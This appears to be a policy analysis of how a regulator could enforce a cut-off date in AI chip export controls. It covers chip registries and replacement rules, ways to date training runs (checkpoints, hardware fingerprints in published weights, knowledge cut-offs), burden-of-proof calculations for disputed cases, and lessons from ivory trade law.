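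Regulators also have reason to be wary of leaving the checks to Nvidia, which profits from selling the chips. In November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. In December he told senators that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some of its inspections were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. A regulator can hardly do without Nvidia, which knows what it shipped and controls the chips' software, but the regulator can run its own landmarks and send its own inspectors.

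The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

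Signal-delay checks should be fairly cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The top of that annual range is under 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS in 2027. Inspections and a reliable registry would cost more, because people have to visit buildings and resolve mismatched entries.

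Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale, and that knowing where a chip is means little without knowing who uses it. This is a serious objection to using location checks to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power, but a weaker one for a cut-off date, because the regulator doesn't need to follow chips minute by minute. A signed answer every few months would be enough to show that a listed chip still existed.

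The harder problem is that exempt chips are old. The March text of the Chip Security Act applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip within a foreign country, so a chip already running in Johor would not have to meet the requirement until somebody moved or sold it. The Fleet Intelligence software has a similar gap. It runs on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but according to TecnoAndroid, only the two newer generations have its signed attestation. Under a cut-off at the end of 2023, Nvidia's exempt chips would all be Hoppers or older, and a dishonest operator might be able to falsify the identifiers those chips report.

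Updates may narrow this gap. Nvidia has considered extending location checks to the older Hopper and Ampere generations, and developers have built a basic prototype for the H100. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching separate devices to existing chips to monitor network traffic or power use, but these need further research. Until such tools work, inspectors would have to rely on seals, cameras and visits for the oldest chips.

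Owners of old chips want the exemption, so a regulator can require them to register, install any available monitoring software and admit inspectors in return. An owner who refused would keep the chips but would need a licence to use them, as buyers of new chips would.

### Replacing exempt chips

A registry also has to account for chips that break. Suppose one of a company's 10,000 exempt chips fails and the manufacturer replaces it under warranty. If every replacement is also exempt, the company can keep 10,000 exempt chips indefinitely. It also has a reason to report working chips as broken, sell them, and install faster ones.

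American air-pollution law shows how long an exemption for existing equipment can last. The Clean Air Act let existing power plants avoid modern pollution controls until their owners modified them. Regulators did not count "routine" repair and replacement as modification, and owners kept some plants running for decades. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to treat a replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the value of the whole unit, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2006.

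How much a ban on replacements would hurt honest owners depends on how often chips fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 exempt chips would lose about 220 in five years. But when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, it counted 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days, an annual rate of about 9%. Many of those faults may not have required a new chip. If all of them had, a company losing chips at that rate would have about 6,200 of its 10,000 left after five years.

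A regulator that allows replacements first has to define what counts as one. It makes sense to attach the exemption to the processor and its secret key, so that an owner can repair a fan, a power supply or a circuit board without affecting the chip's status. If the exemption belonged to the server, an owner could replace all eight processors and keep the exemption. US machine-gun law similarly lets owners of guns registered before the 1986 cut-off replace worn parts, but a new receiver, the part that legally counts as the gun, makes it a new gun.

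A replacement chip should become exempt only after the owner has given up the broken one. The registry would close the old chip's entry, link it to the new one, and record what happened to the old chip. Manufacturers sometimes repair returned chips and send them to other customers, so they would have to report those repaired chips too. Otherwise the old chip and its replacement could both be used under the same exemption.

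A limit on the replacement's computing power would prevent upgrades, but owners would find it harder to meet once the manufacturer stops making the old model. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so an owner might have to retire three H100s to install one. Stocks of refurbished H100s would let owners avoid this problem for some years.

Even under these conditions, an owner could refill the same place repeatedly. The rule could allow each original chip to be replaced once and not allow the replacement to be replaced. A company with 10,000 exempt chips could then install at most 10,000 more, and the number of exempt chips would eventually fall to zero. An annual limit of 1% would slow abuse further by letting the company replace no more than 100 chips a year without special permission.

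A fixed end date is simpler. If every exemption, including those for replacement chips, expired five years after the cut-off, a replacement installed four years after the cut-off would be exempt for only one year. Owners would have little reason to fake failures near the end, and inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a chip had really broken.

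## Dating a training run

If the rule applies to training runs, a registry of exempt chips is little help, because a company can start a new run on an old chip at any time. The regulator then has to date the run itself. This is harder than dating a chip's delivery, because a large run lasts for months and may start from weights trained years earlier. After the run ends, the chips are used for other work and only files remain, which the developer can copy, delete or re-date.

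### Runs that straddle the cut-off

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days, from 2 May to 9 August, and the cut-off is the end of 30 June. The run uses 10²⁴ FLOP a day, which would take about 29,000 H100s working at 40% of their advertised 16-bit speed. By the cut-off, the developer has trained for 60 days and used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with 4 × 10²⁵ left.

| What the rule counts | The run | Result |
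|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 May | Exempt |
| Finish | 9 August | Not exempt |
| Computation after the cut-off | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered if the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, but not if it is 10²⁶ |

A developer could get around each of these rules. If the start counts, the developer can begin dozens of runs in June, pause them, and continue any of them for years. If the finish counts, it can call the weights of 30 June a finished model and describe the other 40 days as a new, smaller run. If later computation counts, it can split the work into several runs that each stay below the threshold and start where the last one stopped.

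A regulator could stop developers from splitting training runs by counting all the computation since the cut-off that went into a model's weights, including any inherited from an earlier model. The European Commission's guidelines similarly treat later work on a model as part of its lifecycle.

Counting computation is probably the fairest of the three rules, but it needs the most evidence, because the investigator has to know the run's speed as well as its dates. If the developer had doubled the run's speed on 1 July, the last 40 days would have supplied 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the total instead of 4 × 10²⁵, with the same start and finish dates. Developers also sometimes return to an earlier copy of the weights when training goes wrong. The abandoned work used the chips but contributed nothing to the finished model, so the rule has to specify whether it counts.

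### Repeating part of a declared run

A developer that wants an exemption can disclose its records. The training log normally gives the time of each step, the model's error at that point, and any faults that interrupted training. Developers also periodically save checkpoints (copies of the weights) so that a fault doesn't lose them weeks of work. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and several times that with the extra numbers needed to resume training. Because of this size, a developer may have deleted most of its checkpoints before anyone asks for them.

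Inspectors can test these records by repeating some of the training. For example, they can take the checkpoint from the end of day 20, run the declared code on the declared data for day 21, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit combines this check with a new chip function that would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would have to keep enough information to prove how it had produced those weights.

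Repeating five randomly chosen days of the 100-day run would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer had invented the records for 40 of the days, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of those 40 was among the five repeated.

The repeated result won't match the checkpoint exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to allow for small differences, which a cheat can exploit. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a check of this kind, "proof-of-learning", in 2021 and argued that faking the checkpoints would take as much computation as honest training. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Congyu Fang and colleagues found ways to fake them with less computation, and these worked across different settings of the check.

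Developers will also be reluctant to hand over their weights and data. Baker and colleagues consider ways to check declared work confidentially, but warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

Successfully repeating a training run shows that the declared data and code produce the model's weights, and roughly how much computation that takes. It doesn't show when the original run happened, because the same computation produces the same result on any date. A developer could do the whole run in July and August, put June dates on the checkpoints, and pass every test.

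Evidence of a training run's date has to come from outside the calculation itself. One source is a checkpoint hash that the developer filed with a regulator at the time. The chip snapshots Shavit proposes would be another if inspectors had collected them by the cut-off, but chips now in use don't make them.

Because each checkpoint depends on the one before, a single reliable date can help date much of a run. If inspectors have proof that the day-60 checkpoint existed on 30 June, the developer must have done the first 60 days' work by then. Training data can show the earliest date that work could have been done. If the data for day 55 of another run includes a news article from 10 July, the developer did the work for day 55 and every later day on or after 10 July. The developer can't drop the article from the records, because inspectors repeating the calculation would then get different weights.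 Finding only old articles doesn't show that the work was done early, since many developers assemble their data long before they use it.

The developer's hardware also limits how much computation it could have done by the cut-off. Suppose it claims to have completed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 30 June, but electricity records show that its 10,000 H100s first had power on 2 May. In those 60 days, the chips could have done only about 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at their full advertised 16-bit speed, and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a realistic 40% of that speed. The developer would have to show that it rented more chips or used 8-bit arithmetic, which can double the speed. With 8-bit arithmetic alone, its chips would still have done only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of the higher speed.

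### Hardware traces in published weights

If the developer refuses to help, an investigator may have only the model's finished weights. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a method for using finished weights to infer what kind of chip generated a model's starting weights. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* applies this method to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, and concludes that all four companies had access to Nvidia chips that need a US licence for export to China.

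Every weight needs a starting value before training begins. PyTorch, the software most developers use, gets these values from a generator called Philox. The numbers look random, but anyone who knows the "seed", the number that starts the generator, can produce them again. To save time, a chip divides the job among many threads, which work in parallel and each produce their own sequence of numbers. In simplified form, if there are *T* threads, thread *j* fills positions

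*j*, *j* + *T*, *j* + 2*T*, and so on.

With 48 threads, the first thread puts three numbers in positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, it puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81.

For a large set of weights, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's streaming multiprocessors (Nvidia's name for its processing units). *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) gives the total thread counts for three groups of chips.

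| Nvidia chips | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

An H100 would therefore fill position 300,000 with the second number from thread 29,664, while a B200 would fill it with the first number from thread 300,000. Chips in the same row of the table have the same number of threads, so this method can't distinguish between them.

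Training then changes most of the weights but leaves some at their starting values. A language model has a row of weights for each word or symbol in its vocabulary, and if a symbol never appears in the training data, training may leave its row unchanged. Other weights change but remain slightly correlated with their starting values. Even a faint correlation can be detected if there are enough weights. A correlation of *r* across *n* weights is roughly *r*√*n* standard deviations above chance, so a correlation of 0.02 across a million weights is about 20 standard deviations above chance.

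*SeedPrints*, by Tong and colleagues, independently supports this part of the argument. In experiments on models built like Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen, they could still distinguish models by their seeds after large-scale training and later adaptation, though they were not identifying chips.

DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern in each model. In a search that large, some combinations will match well by chance. The best of *N* random results should reach about √(2 ln *N*) sigma, which is 7.7 for six trillion, close to the 8 that Unemployment Labs gives. The strongest results for the six models that matched Nvidia's Blackwell generation ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. DePue also tested each combination on weights he had left out of the search.

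Those figures rule out luck, but a different chip with the same layout would produce equally strong results. DePue therefore ran PyTorch on real chips. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit, and that changing the seed by one broke the match. The Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that 16 of the other 24 rows were highly correlated with the chip's output and that training had partly altered the remaining 8. An H100 reproduced none of the selected rows.

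The result was the opposite for the older DeepSeek-V3, where the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, DePue rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 preserved rows he tested.

He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched the disclosures every time. This is encouraging, but a method that was wrong 11% of the time would still get all 24 right about 6% of the time.

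The results for the four Chinese developers show a change of hardware between model generations.

| Developer | Last model before the change, matching Hopper | Later models matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
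| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper.

DePue found only one alternative to Blackwell, AMD's MI300X. It has 304 usable processing units, but an operator can limit it to 148 or 152, and DePue confirmed that it then produces the same layouts. Nvidia and AMD chips differ slightly in one calculation, which gave different results for 377 of V4-Flash's surviving values. The published weights matched the Nvidia result for 363 of these and the AMD result for none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue thinks they were very unlikely to have been trained on AMD chips, since someone would have had to configure a whole cluster in this odd way.

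### How many chips, and for how long

DePue also estimated how many Blackwell chips each run had used. The number of chips is approximately

6 × active weights × training tokens / (chip speed × 35% × duration),

where tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, active weights are those the model uses for each token, and 35% is the share of the chip's advertised speed that he assumes the run achieved.

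Published versions of the estimates differ. The version of the report dated 12 November estimates that Kimi K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 chips and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 2,000 to 2,500, and its best estimates for five runs total 6,600 to 9,250. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives a total of about 12,000, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. The Russian article gives 4,500 for K3 alone. DePue revised the report, but it is unclear which of these figures came last. The Vanguard notes that the researchers are not confident in their chip counts.

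The uncertainty matters less for dating than it might seem, because the formula gives the number of chips only after someone assumes a duration. DePue assumed two to three months for most of the runs, so using his chip count to work out how long a run took would be circular.

The formula does give a number of chip-days. DeepSeek disclosed that V3 has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% of an H800's 16-bit speed, that is about 110,000 chip-days. The run would have taken about 54 days on the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used, or about 107 days on half as many.

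### Using a hardware match to date a run

A hardware match sets an earliest possible date for a training run, since the weights can't have been generated before the chip existed. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and began shipping it in volume late that year. If a rule exempted runs that started by the end of 2023, a model whose original weights matched Blackwell would not qualify. Under a cut-off of 30 June 2025, the same match would not show whether the run started in time, because developers had Blackwell chips both before and after that date.

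The investigator has to use the oldest chip that fits the evidence. The B300 came out after the B200, but the method can't distinguish them, so the B200's release sets the earliest possible date for a run on either chip. A careful regulator would also ask Nvidia when it sent out the first samples, because favoured customers receive them before ordinary deliveries begin.

For V4-Flash, the match and the public release place the whole run between about the end of 2024 and April 2026, a period of well over a year. An official's statement may narrow that period. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes a senior American official who said on 23 February that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells. If the official was right and meant V4, DeepSeek had done at least much of the training by then. The official would not say how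 the government knew.

A match with an older chip is much less useful, because companies keep using old chips. Ant Group released Ling-3.0-flash in August 2026, and its starting weights match Hopper chips, which Nvidia has been selling since 2022. Ant could have started training it as early as 2023 or as late as the summer of 2026. A developer seeking an exemption can't rely on a Hopper match, even if its competitors have all moved on to Blackwell.

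The match also dates only the weights that carry it. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* describes Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which has Hopper-era weights and a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot must have added that part after Blackwell existed, but it could have trained the rest earlier. (Financial Express also states that most of the models came from a mix of the two generations. DePue describes only this one as mixed.)

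The six Blackwell models may not represent six separate runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training. But a shared seed is poor evidence of shared weights. DePue recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash, whose starting weights were generated on different generations of chip. DeepSeek presumably kept using the same number.

Investigators can look for inherited weights more directly. *AWM* presents a method of comparing two models' weight matrices to judge whether one was trained from scratch or derived from the other. If a 2027 model contains weights published in 2024, the training that produced those weights predates a 2025 cut-off. The investigator would still have to date any training the developer added.

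Generating starting weights is a tiny part of a run, and a developer can do it on one machine and train on another, so none of this identifies the chips that did most of the training. Kimi K3 may be an example. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* relays a report by The Information that Moonshot used chips belonging to two other Chinese companies and had to link eight-chip Blackwell servers across several data centres. Servers of that kind normally contain B200s or B300s, but K3's starting weights match the GB200 or GB300. Moonshot may have used both kinds, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

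If The Information is right, Moonshot trained K3 without buying the chips. Kasanmascheff also reports an allegation by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, that Moonshot acquired servers containing GB300s and also used some in Thailand. The weights can't show whether either account is true, because a rented chip in Thailand leaves the same pattern as a smuggled one in China. They also can't show when anyone bought the chip, because a company could generate weights in 2026 on a B200 that its owner had acquired a year earlier or the same day.

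The method will become less reliable now that developers know about it. The official cited by Reuters expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips it had used, and DePue could not recover a pattern from the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have hidden the pattern deliberately, or it may have changed its software for some other reason. A developer could hide the pattern by overwriting the unused rows and generating its starting weights in another way.

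A developer could probably also fake an older pattern. DePue's search uses software that calculates what each layout would have produced, and the developer could use similar software to give a new model Hopper's layout. A regulator should therefore trust patterns from before November 2026 more, because developers had little reason to fake them then.

### Checks by other researchers

DePue published the findings himself, and outsiders have repeated only part of the work. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that he said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results independently. He did not name them, so outsiders can't ask them what they checked. Both companies also compete with the Chinese developers, which is a reason to want other replications, though it doesn't mean the researchers are wrong.

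Soha also cites a 14 November analysis, which found that the public code repository had data for only five sets of weights and omitted DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. According to Kasanmascheff, DePue offers the scripts, the selected rows and the test results to reviewers on request.

A replication should be fairly easy to arrange for the models with surviving rows, because the weights are public and anyone can rent a B300 for a few hours. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out that the method requires the right version of the software as well as the right chip, and that it works only on models with published weights. A regulator could apply it to a closed model, such as those OpenAI sells access to, only if the developer handed over the weights.

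Some press accounts overstated the evidence. Owen notes that TechCrunch described the models as trained on the restricted chips, while DePue's report presents this as an inference that the starting weights support but don't prove.

### What a model knows and when it came out

Anyone who can query a model can look for the latest events it can describe. If it can describe an earthquake of 10 July without searching the web, its developer was still training it on or after that day. The tester has to ask about events that nobody could have foreseen, and about enough of them to make lucky guessing unlikely. Random guessing has a 50% chance of picking the winner of one evenly matched football game, but only about a one in a thousand chance of picking the winners of ten.

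Knowledge of a July event shows that the run hadn't finished by 30 June. It doesn't show when the run started or how much computation came after the cut-off. A developer could do nearly all of a 10²⁶ FLOP run by the end of June, then train on July's news in August, using a thousandth as much computation.

A model's ignorance of recent events is even weaker evidence of when it was trained. A developer may train a model in August on text collected in March, or deliberately leave out more recent text. Even a model trained on recent text may know little about the last few months, because people keep writing about events for years afterwards. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predicted versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different months. The versions a model predicted best were often older than its developer's stated cut-off for the training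 data, partly because new web collections contain a lot of old text.

A released model must have finished training by its release date. That date is especially well evidenced if the developer publishes the weights, since thousands of people may download identical copies that day. If a company published the weights of an early version before the cut-off, investigators could treat all the training behind that version as old and count only the training done afterwards. For a closed model, users can prove that the company was offering something under that name at the time, but the company may since have replaced the weights.

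Developers sometimes disclose the hardware they used, which can also set an earliest possible date, but many don't. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the descriptions, code pages and any attached papers of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform as of early May 2026, and found that disclosure was sparse. Some of the signals it did find may be weak evidence of what hardware was used for training, because it looked for terms such as CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which a developer might mention only to explain how to run the finished model.

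A full disclosure can narrow the dates of a training run considerably, even if it gives no calendar dates. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and disclosed that its main training run had used 2,048 H800s for 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days of continuous work. If those figures are right, DeepSeek must have started the run by 2 November 2024. The run can't have started before Nvidia introduced the H800 in early 2023, which leaves more than a year and a half of possible starting dates.

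## Deciding a disputed case

The evidence about a chip or a training run may leave a range of possible dates that spans the cut-off, but a regulator still has to decide whether the exemption applies. The following case and its numbers are invented.

A rule exempts chips delivered on or before 30 June 2025. In 2027 an operator claims the exemption for a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia H200s in 500 eight-chip servers. It bought them from one reseller, which went bankrupt in 2026. The operator's building dates from 2021. An invoice of 20 June 2025 states that the reseller had delivered all 500 servers, and a bank transfer matches the amount. But some of the chips have date codes from after the cut-off, and the reseller's delivery records for May to August 2025 are missing.

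### Splitting the cluster into groups

The building is too old to help date the chips, so the regulator asks the manufacturer when it made and shipped each one, and looks for outsiders who recorded serial numbers. A lender's surveyor listed 120 of the servers in the operator's warehouse on 10 June 2025. No other outsider recorded any until an inspector visited on 14 October.

| Chips | Earliest possible delivery | Latest possible delivery | Result |
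|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 7 July, when the manufacturer began packaging them | 14 October | Not exempt |
| 960 | 2 May, when they left the manufacturer | 10 June | Exempt |
| 2,400 | 22 May, when they left the manufacturer | 14 October | Undecided |

The date of manufacture is enough to disqualify the 640 chips. They might have been warranty replacements for older chips, but the manufacturer has no record of replacing any. The 960 chips qualify even without the invoice as evidence.

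If the regulator had treated the cluster as a single item, it might have rejected all 4,000 chips because some were late, or accepted them all because the invoice covered them. The late chips still affect the rest of the claim, because an invoice that lists 80 servers whose chips did not yet exist is less reliable evidence about the other servers.

### Estimating a probability for the rest

The regulator can estimate the probability that the reseller delivered the remaining 2,400 chips by the cut-off, starting with what happened to similar chips. Half of the servers that the manufacturer shipped to other resellers in the same week of May reached their buyers by 30 June, so the starting odds of early delivery are 1 to 1.

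Each piece of evidence then changes the odds according to its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if delivery was early / probability of the evidence if delivery was late

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio above 1 supports the operator, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

| Evidence | Probability if early | Probability if late | Ratio | Odds so far | Chance of early delivery |
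|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar servers | | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The invoice | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The operator's receiving report, dated 18 June | 75% | 25% | 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| The gap in the reseller's records | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| No rise in the building's power use until August | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The missing records count only slightly against the operator. Someone hiding a late sale would have a reason to destroy them, but bankrupt companies often lose files anyway. The power records are also weak evidence, since servers delivered in June could have stayed in their crates until August.

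This calculation multiplies the ratios for the invoice and the receiving report, which is correct only if the two documents are independent. Suppose an auditor notices that both misspell the model name in the same way, and a warehouse clerk admits copying the report from the invoice without counting anything. The clerk would have written the same report whether or not the servers had arrived. The correct ratio for the two documents together is

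P(invoice | early) / P(invoice | late) × P(report | invoice, early) / P(report | invoice, late).

The second fraction is now 1 instead of 3, so the final odds of early delivery fall from 3:1 to 1:1, and the chance falls from 75% to 50%. If the clerk had counted some of the boxes but copied the date, the second fraction might be 1.5 and the chance 60%.

The ratios are judgements, so the regulator should test how much the result depends on them. With a ratio of 2 for the invoice instead of 4, the 50% becomes 33%, and with a ratio of 8 it becomes 67%. If a reasonable change in one ratio can reverse the decision, the regulator would do better to look for another record than to argue about the number. It could also improve its ratios by checking how often similar invoices proved correct in cases that other evidence later settled.

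If the reseller sent all 300 servers in one delivery, either all 2,400 chips are exempt or none are. A 50% chance that the chips arrived early therefore does not mean that half of them did.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the party with the burden of proof must show that its version is more likely than not. If the probability of early delivery is 75%, the operator wins whether it has to prove early delivery or the regulator has to prove late delivery. If the probability is 50%, neither side can prove its case, so the party with the burden loses. The clerk's admission therefore changes the result only if the operator has to prove early delivery.

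The law could also set a higher standard. If *p* is the probability that a chip is early, *W* the harm from wrongly exempting a late chip and *C* the harm from wrongly denying an exemption to an early one, the regulator minimises the expected harm by granting the exemption when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *C*).

If wrongly exempting a chip does four times as much harm as wrongly covering one, the operator should have to show at least an 80% probability that it acquired the chip before the cut-off. A 75% probability would not be enough.

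A third possibility, if there is a registry, is to presume that any chip not registered by a deadline is late.

To compare the errors, suppose that owners claim exemptions for 10,000 chips whose delivery dates nobody can now prove, and that 6,000 of these were delivered before the cut-off. For the third rule, suppose also that owners registered 90% of the early chips in time and falsely registered 10% of the late ones.

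| Rule | Late chips wrongly exempted | Early chips wrongly covered | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator must prove late delivery | 4,000 | 0 | The public, and competitors who paid for licences |
| The holder must prove early delivery | 0 | 6,000 | Holders with poor records |
| Unregistered chips are presumed late | 400 | 600 | Holders who missed the deadline |

The third rule does well here because of the assumptions about registration. If the registry opened a year after a retroactive cut-off, late buyers would have had time to invent a history for their chips, and half of the late chips might get onto the list. The rule would then wrongly exempt 2,000 chips.

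Putting the burden of proof on the holder is hardest on small organisations. A large cloud company can ask its auditors, insurers and lenders for old records, but a university that bought two servers from a reseller may have only an emailed receipt, and may not hear about a registration deadline until it has passed. A regulator could accept weaker evidence from owners of a few chips, provided it counts all chips with the same ultimate owner together, so that a large company can't qualify by splitting its claim.

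### What happened with ivory

Ivory traders have had to prove the age of their goods for decades. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) relaxes its rules for items acquired before the treaty covered the species, if the exporting country's authority is satisfied about the date. CITES *Resolution Conf. 13.6 (Rev. CoP16)* defines the acquisition date as the date the animal was taken from the wild or born in captivity. If nobody can prove that date, it is the "earliest provable date on which it was first possessed by any person".

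The CITES rule settles an undecided case against the holder by treating the latest possible date as the true one. But a chip regulator would have to change the words "any person", because the manufacturer and the reseller provably had the 2,400 chips in May 2025, so the CITES wording would exempt them all. If the rule counted only possession by the current holder, the date would be 14 October and none of the chips would be exempt.

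Japan's ivory trade shows what can happen when the law puts the burden of proof on holders but accepts almost any evidence. An owner who wants to sell a whole tusk has to register it as acquired before the international ban. From 1995 to mid-2019, a statement from a relative or acquaintance was enough. *Japan's Tireless Ivory Market* (Sakamoto, 2022) uses replies from the environment ministry to show that 98% of the tusks registered between January 2016 and September 2019 rested on such statements, three-quarters of them from family members. Sakamoto runs a group that campaigns to close the market.

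In August 2017 Japan's Ministry of the Environment began a campaign to get owners to register their tusks, and warned that it would tighten the rules afterwards. Owners registered 3,968 tusks before the campaign ended in May 2019. According to The Japan Times (2019), the annual weight of registered ivory rose from below 20 tons to about 30 tons in 2018, and officials thought owners were rushing to use the lax system. The ministry's *FAQ on Ivory* (2020) instead attributed the recent increase to public awareness of the rules and to elderly people disposing of their property.

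Since July 2019, applicants have had to support a statement with radiocarbon dating or other objective documents. Registrations fell from 2,291 tusks in 2019 to 68 in 2020, and stayed below 100 a year until at least 2023, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. A rush to register early would explain part of the fall, but its effect should have faded within four years. The missing applicants were probably a mix of people with false claims and honest owners who didn't think the test was worth the trouble. National Geographic (2019) reports that officials had expected carbon dating to be burdensome enough to dissuade private owners from selling.

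Nobody can tell from these figures how many of the earlier statements were false. Many may have been true, because Japan imported about 2,006 tons of ivory between 1981 and 1989 and owners had registered only 384 tons by the end of 2015. A Japanese family's tusk could easily be legal even if a cousin's statement added nothing to the evidence. The new requirement did not apply to tusks already on the register. By the end of 2023, only 307 of the roughly 16,680 tusks on the register, or less than 2%, had radiocarbon results.

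A test in Europe gives a better idea of how often sellers' claims are wrong. In 2018 the campaign group Avaaz had 109 pieces of ivory dated at Oxford University. Sellers in ten countries had advertised them as made before 1947, the EU's cut-off for antique ivory, or had given no date. About 74% were later. Earth League International, which bought the pieces, chose them to cover different kinds of seller and price, so the figure may not hold for the whole market. BBC's *Legal EU ivory sales 'condemn elephants'* explains that the test dates when the ivory grew and that the elephant may have died decades later, so the figure may also be too low for these pieces.

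The test works because nuclear explosions in the 1950s and 1960s greatly increased the amount of radioactive carbon in the air, and the level has fallen since. A growing tusk takes up carbon through the elephant's food, so a laboratory can match the newest part of the tusk to a year. In *14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles*, Cerling, Brown and colleagues (2022) found that samples of known age differed from the atmospheric curve by about one year, plus or minus one year.

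Cerling and colleagues used the method on tusks seized in Uganda in 2019, some of which had markings from a government stockpile in Burundi. A CITES representative had catalogued that stockpile of 84 tons in 1989 and concluded that most of it was old. They dated 11 of the seized tusks and found that nine came from elephants that had died between 1985 and 1988, one to four years before the inspection. The dating supported the markings but cast doubt on the representative's conclusion. Eleven tusks from one seizure are too few to show how much of the stockpile was recent.

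Radiocarbon dating has the same limitation as a chip's date code. It can disprove a claim that a tusk is old, but, as Sakamoto points out, it can't show when the present owner got the tusk. Someone could smuggle in a tusk from an elephant that died in 1980 and pass the test. Japan also lets applicants take the sample themselves, choose the laboratory and send photographs as proof, so they could send in a piece of a different tusk.

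Dealers could also avoid Japan's register by cutting up their tusks, because only whole ones need registration. Sakamoto estimates that they cut up 14.4 tons of unregistered tusks in the year to March 2017, before a deadline to register every whole tusk they held. A chip rule that exempted small clusters from registration would give owners a similar reason to break up large ones.

Under its ivory rules, Britain asks for more evidence when more is at stake. According to WTO's *Items made of or containing ivory*, sellers can register items under the standard exemptions instantly by making a declaration. An application for a pre-1918 item of outstanding artistic, cultural or historical value can take up to 35 working days. The law quoted in The National Archives' *Victor Roy James v The Secretary of State* requires the minister to refuse such an application unless satisfied that it is complete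 and that the item doesn't clearly fail the test. If the application passes this check, experts at an approved institution assess the item.

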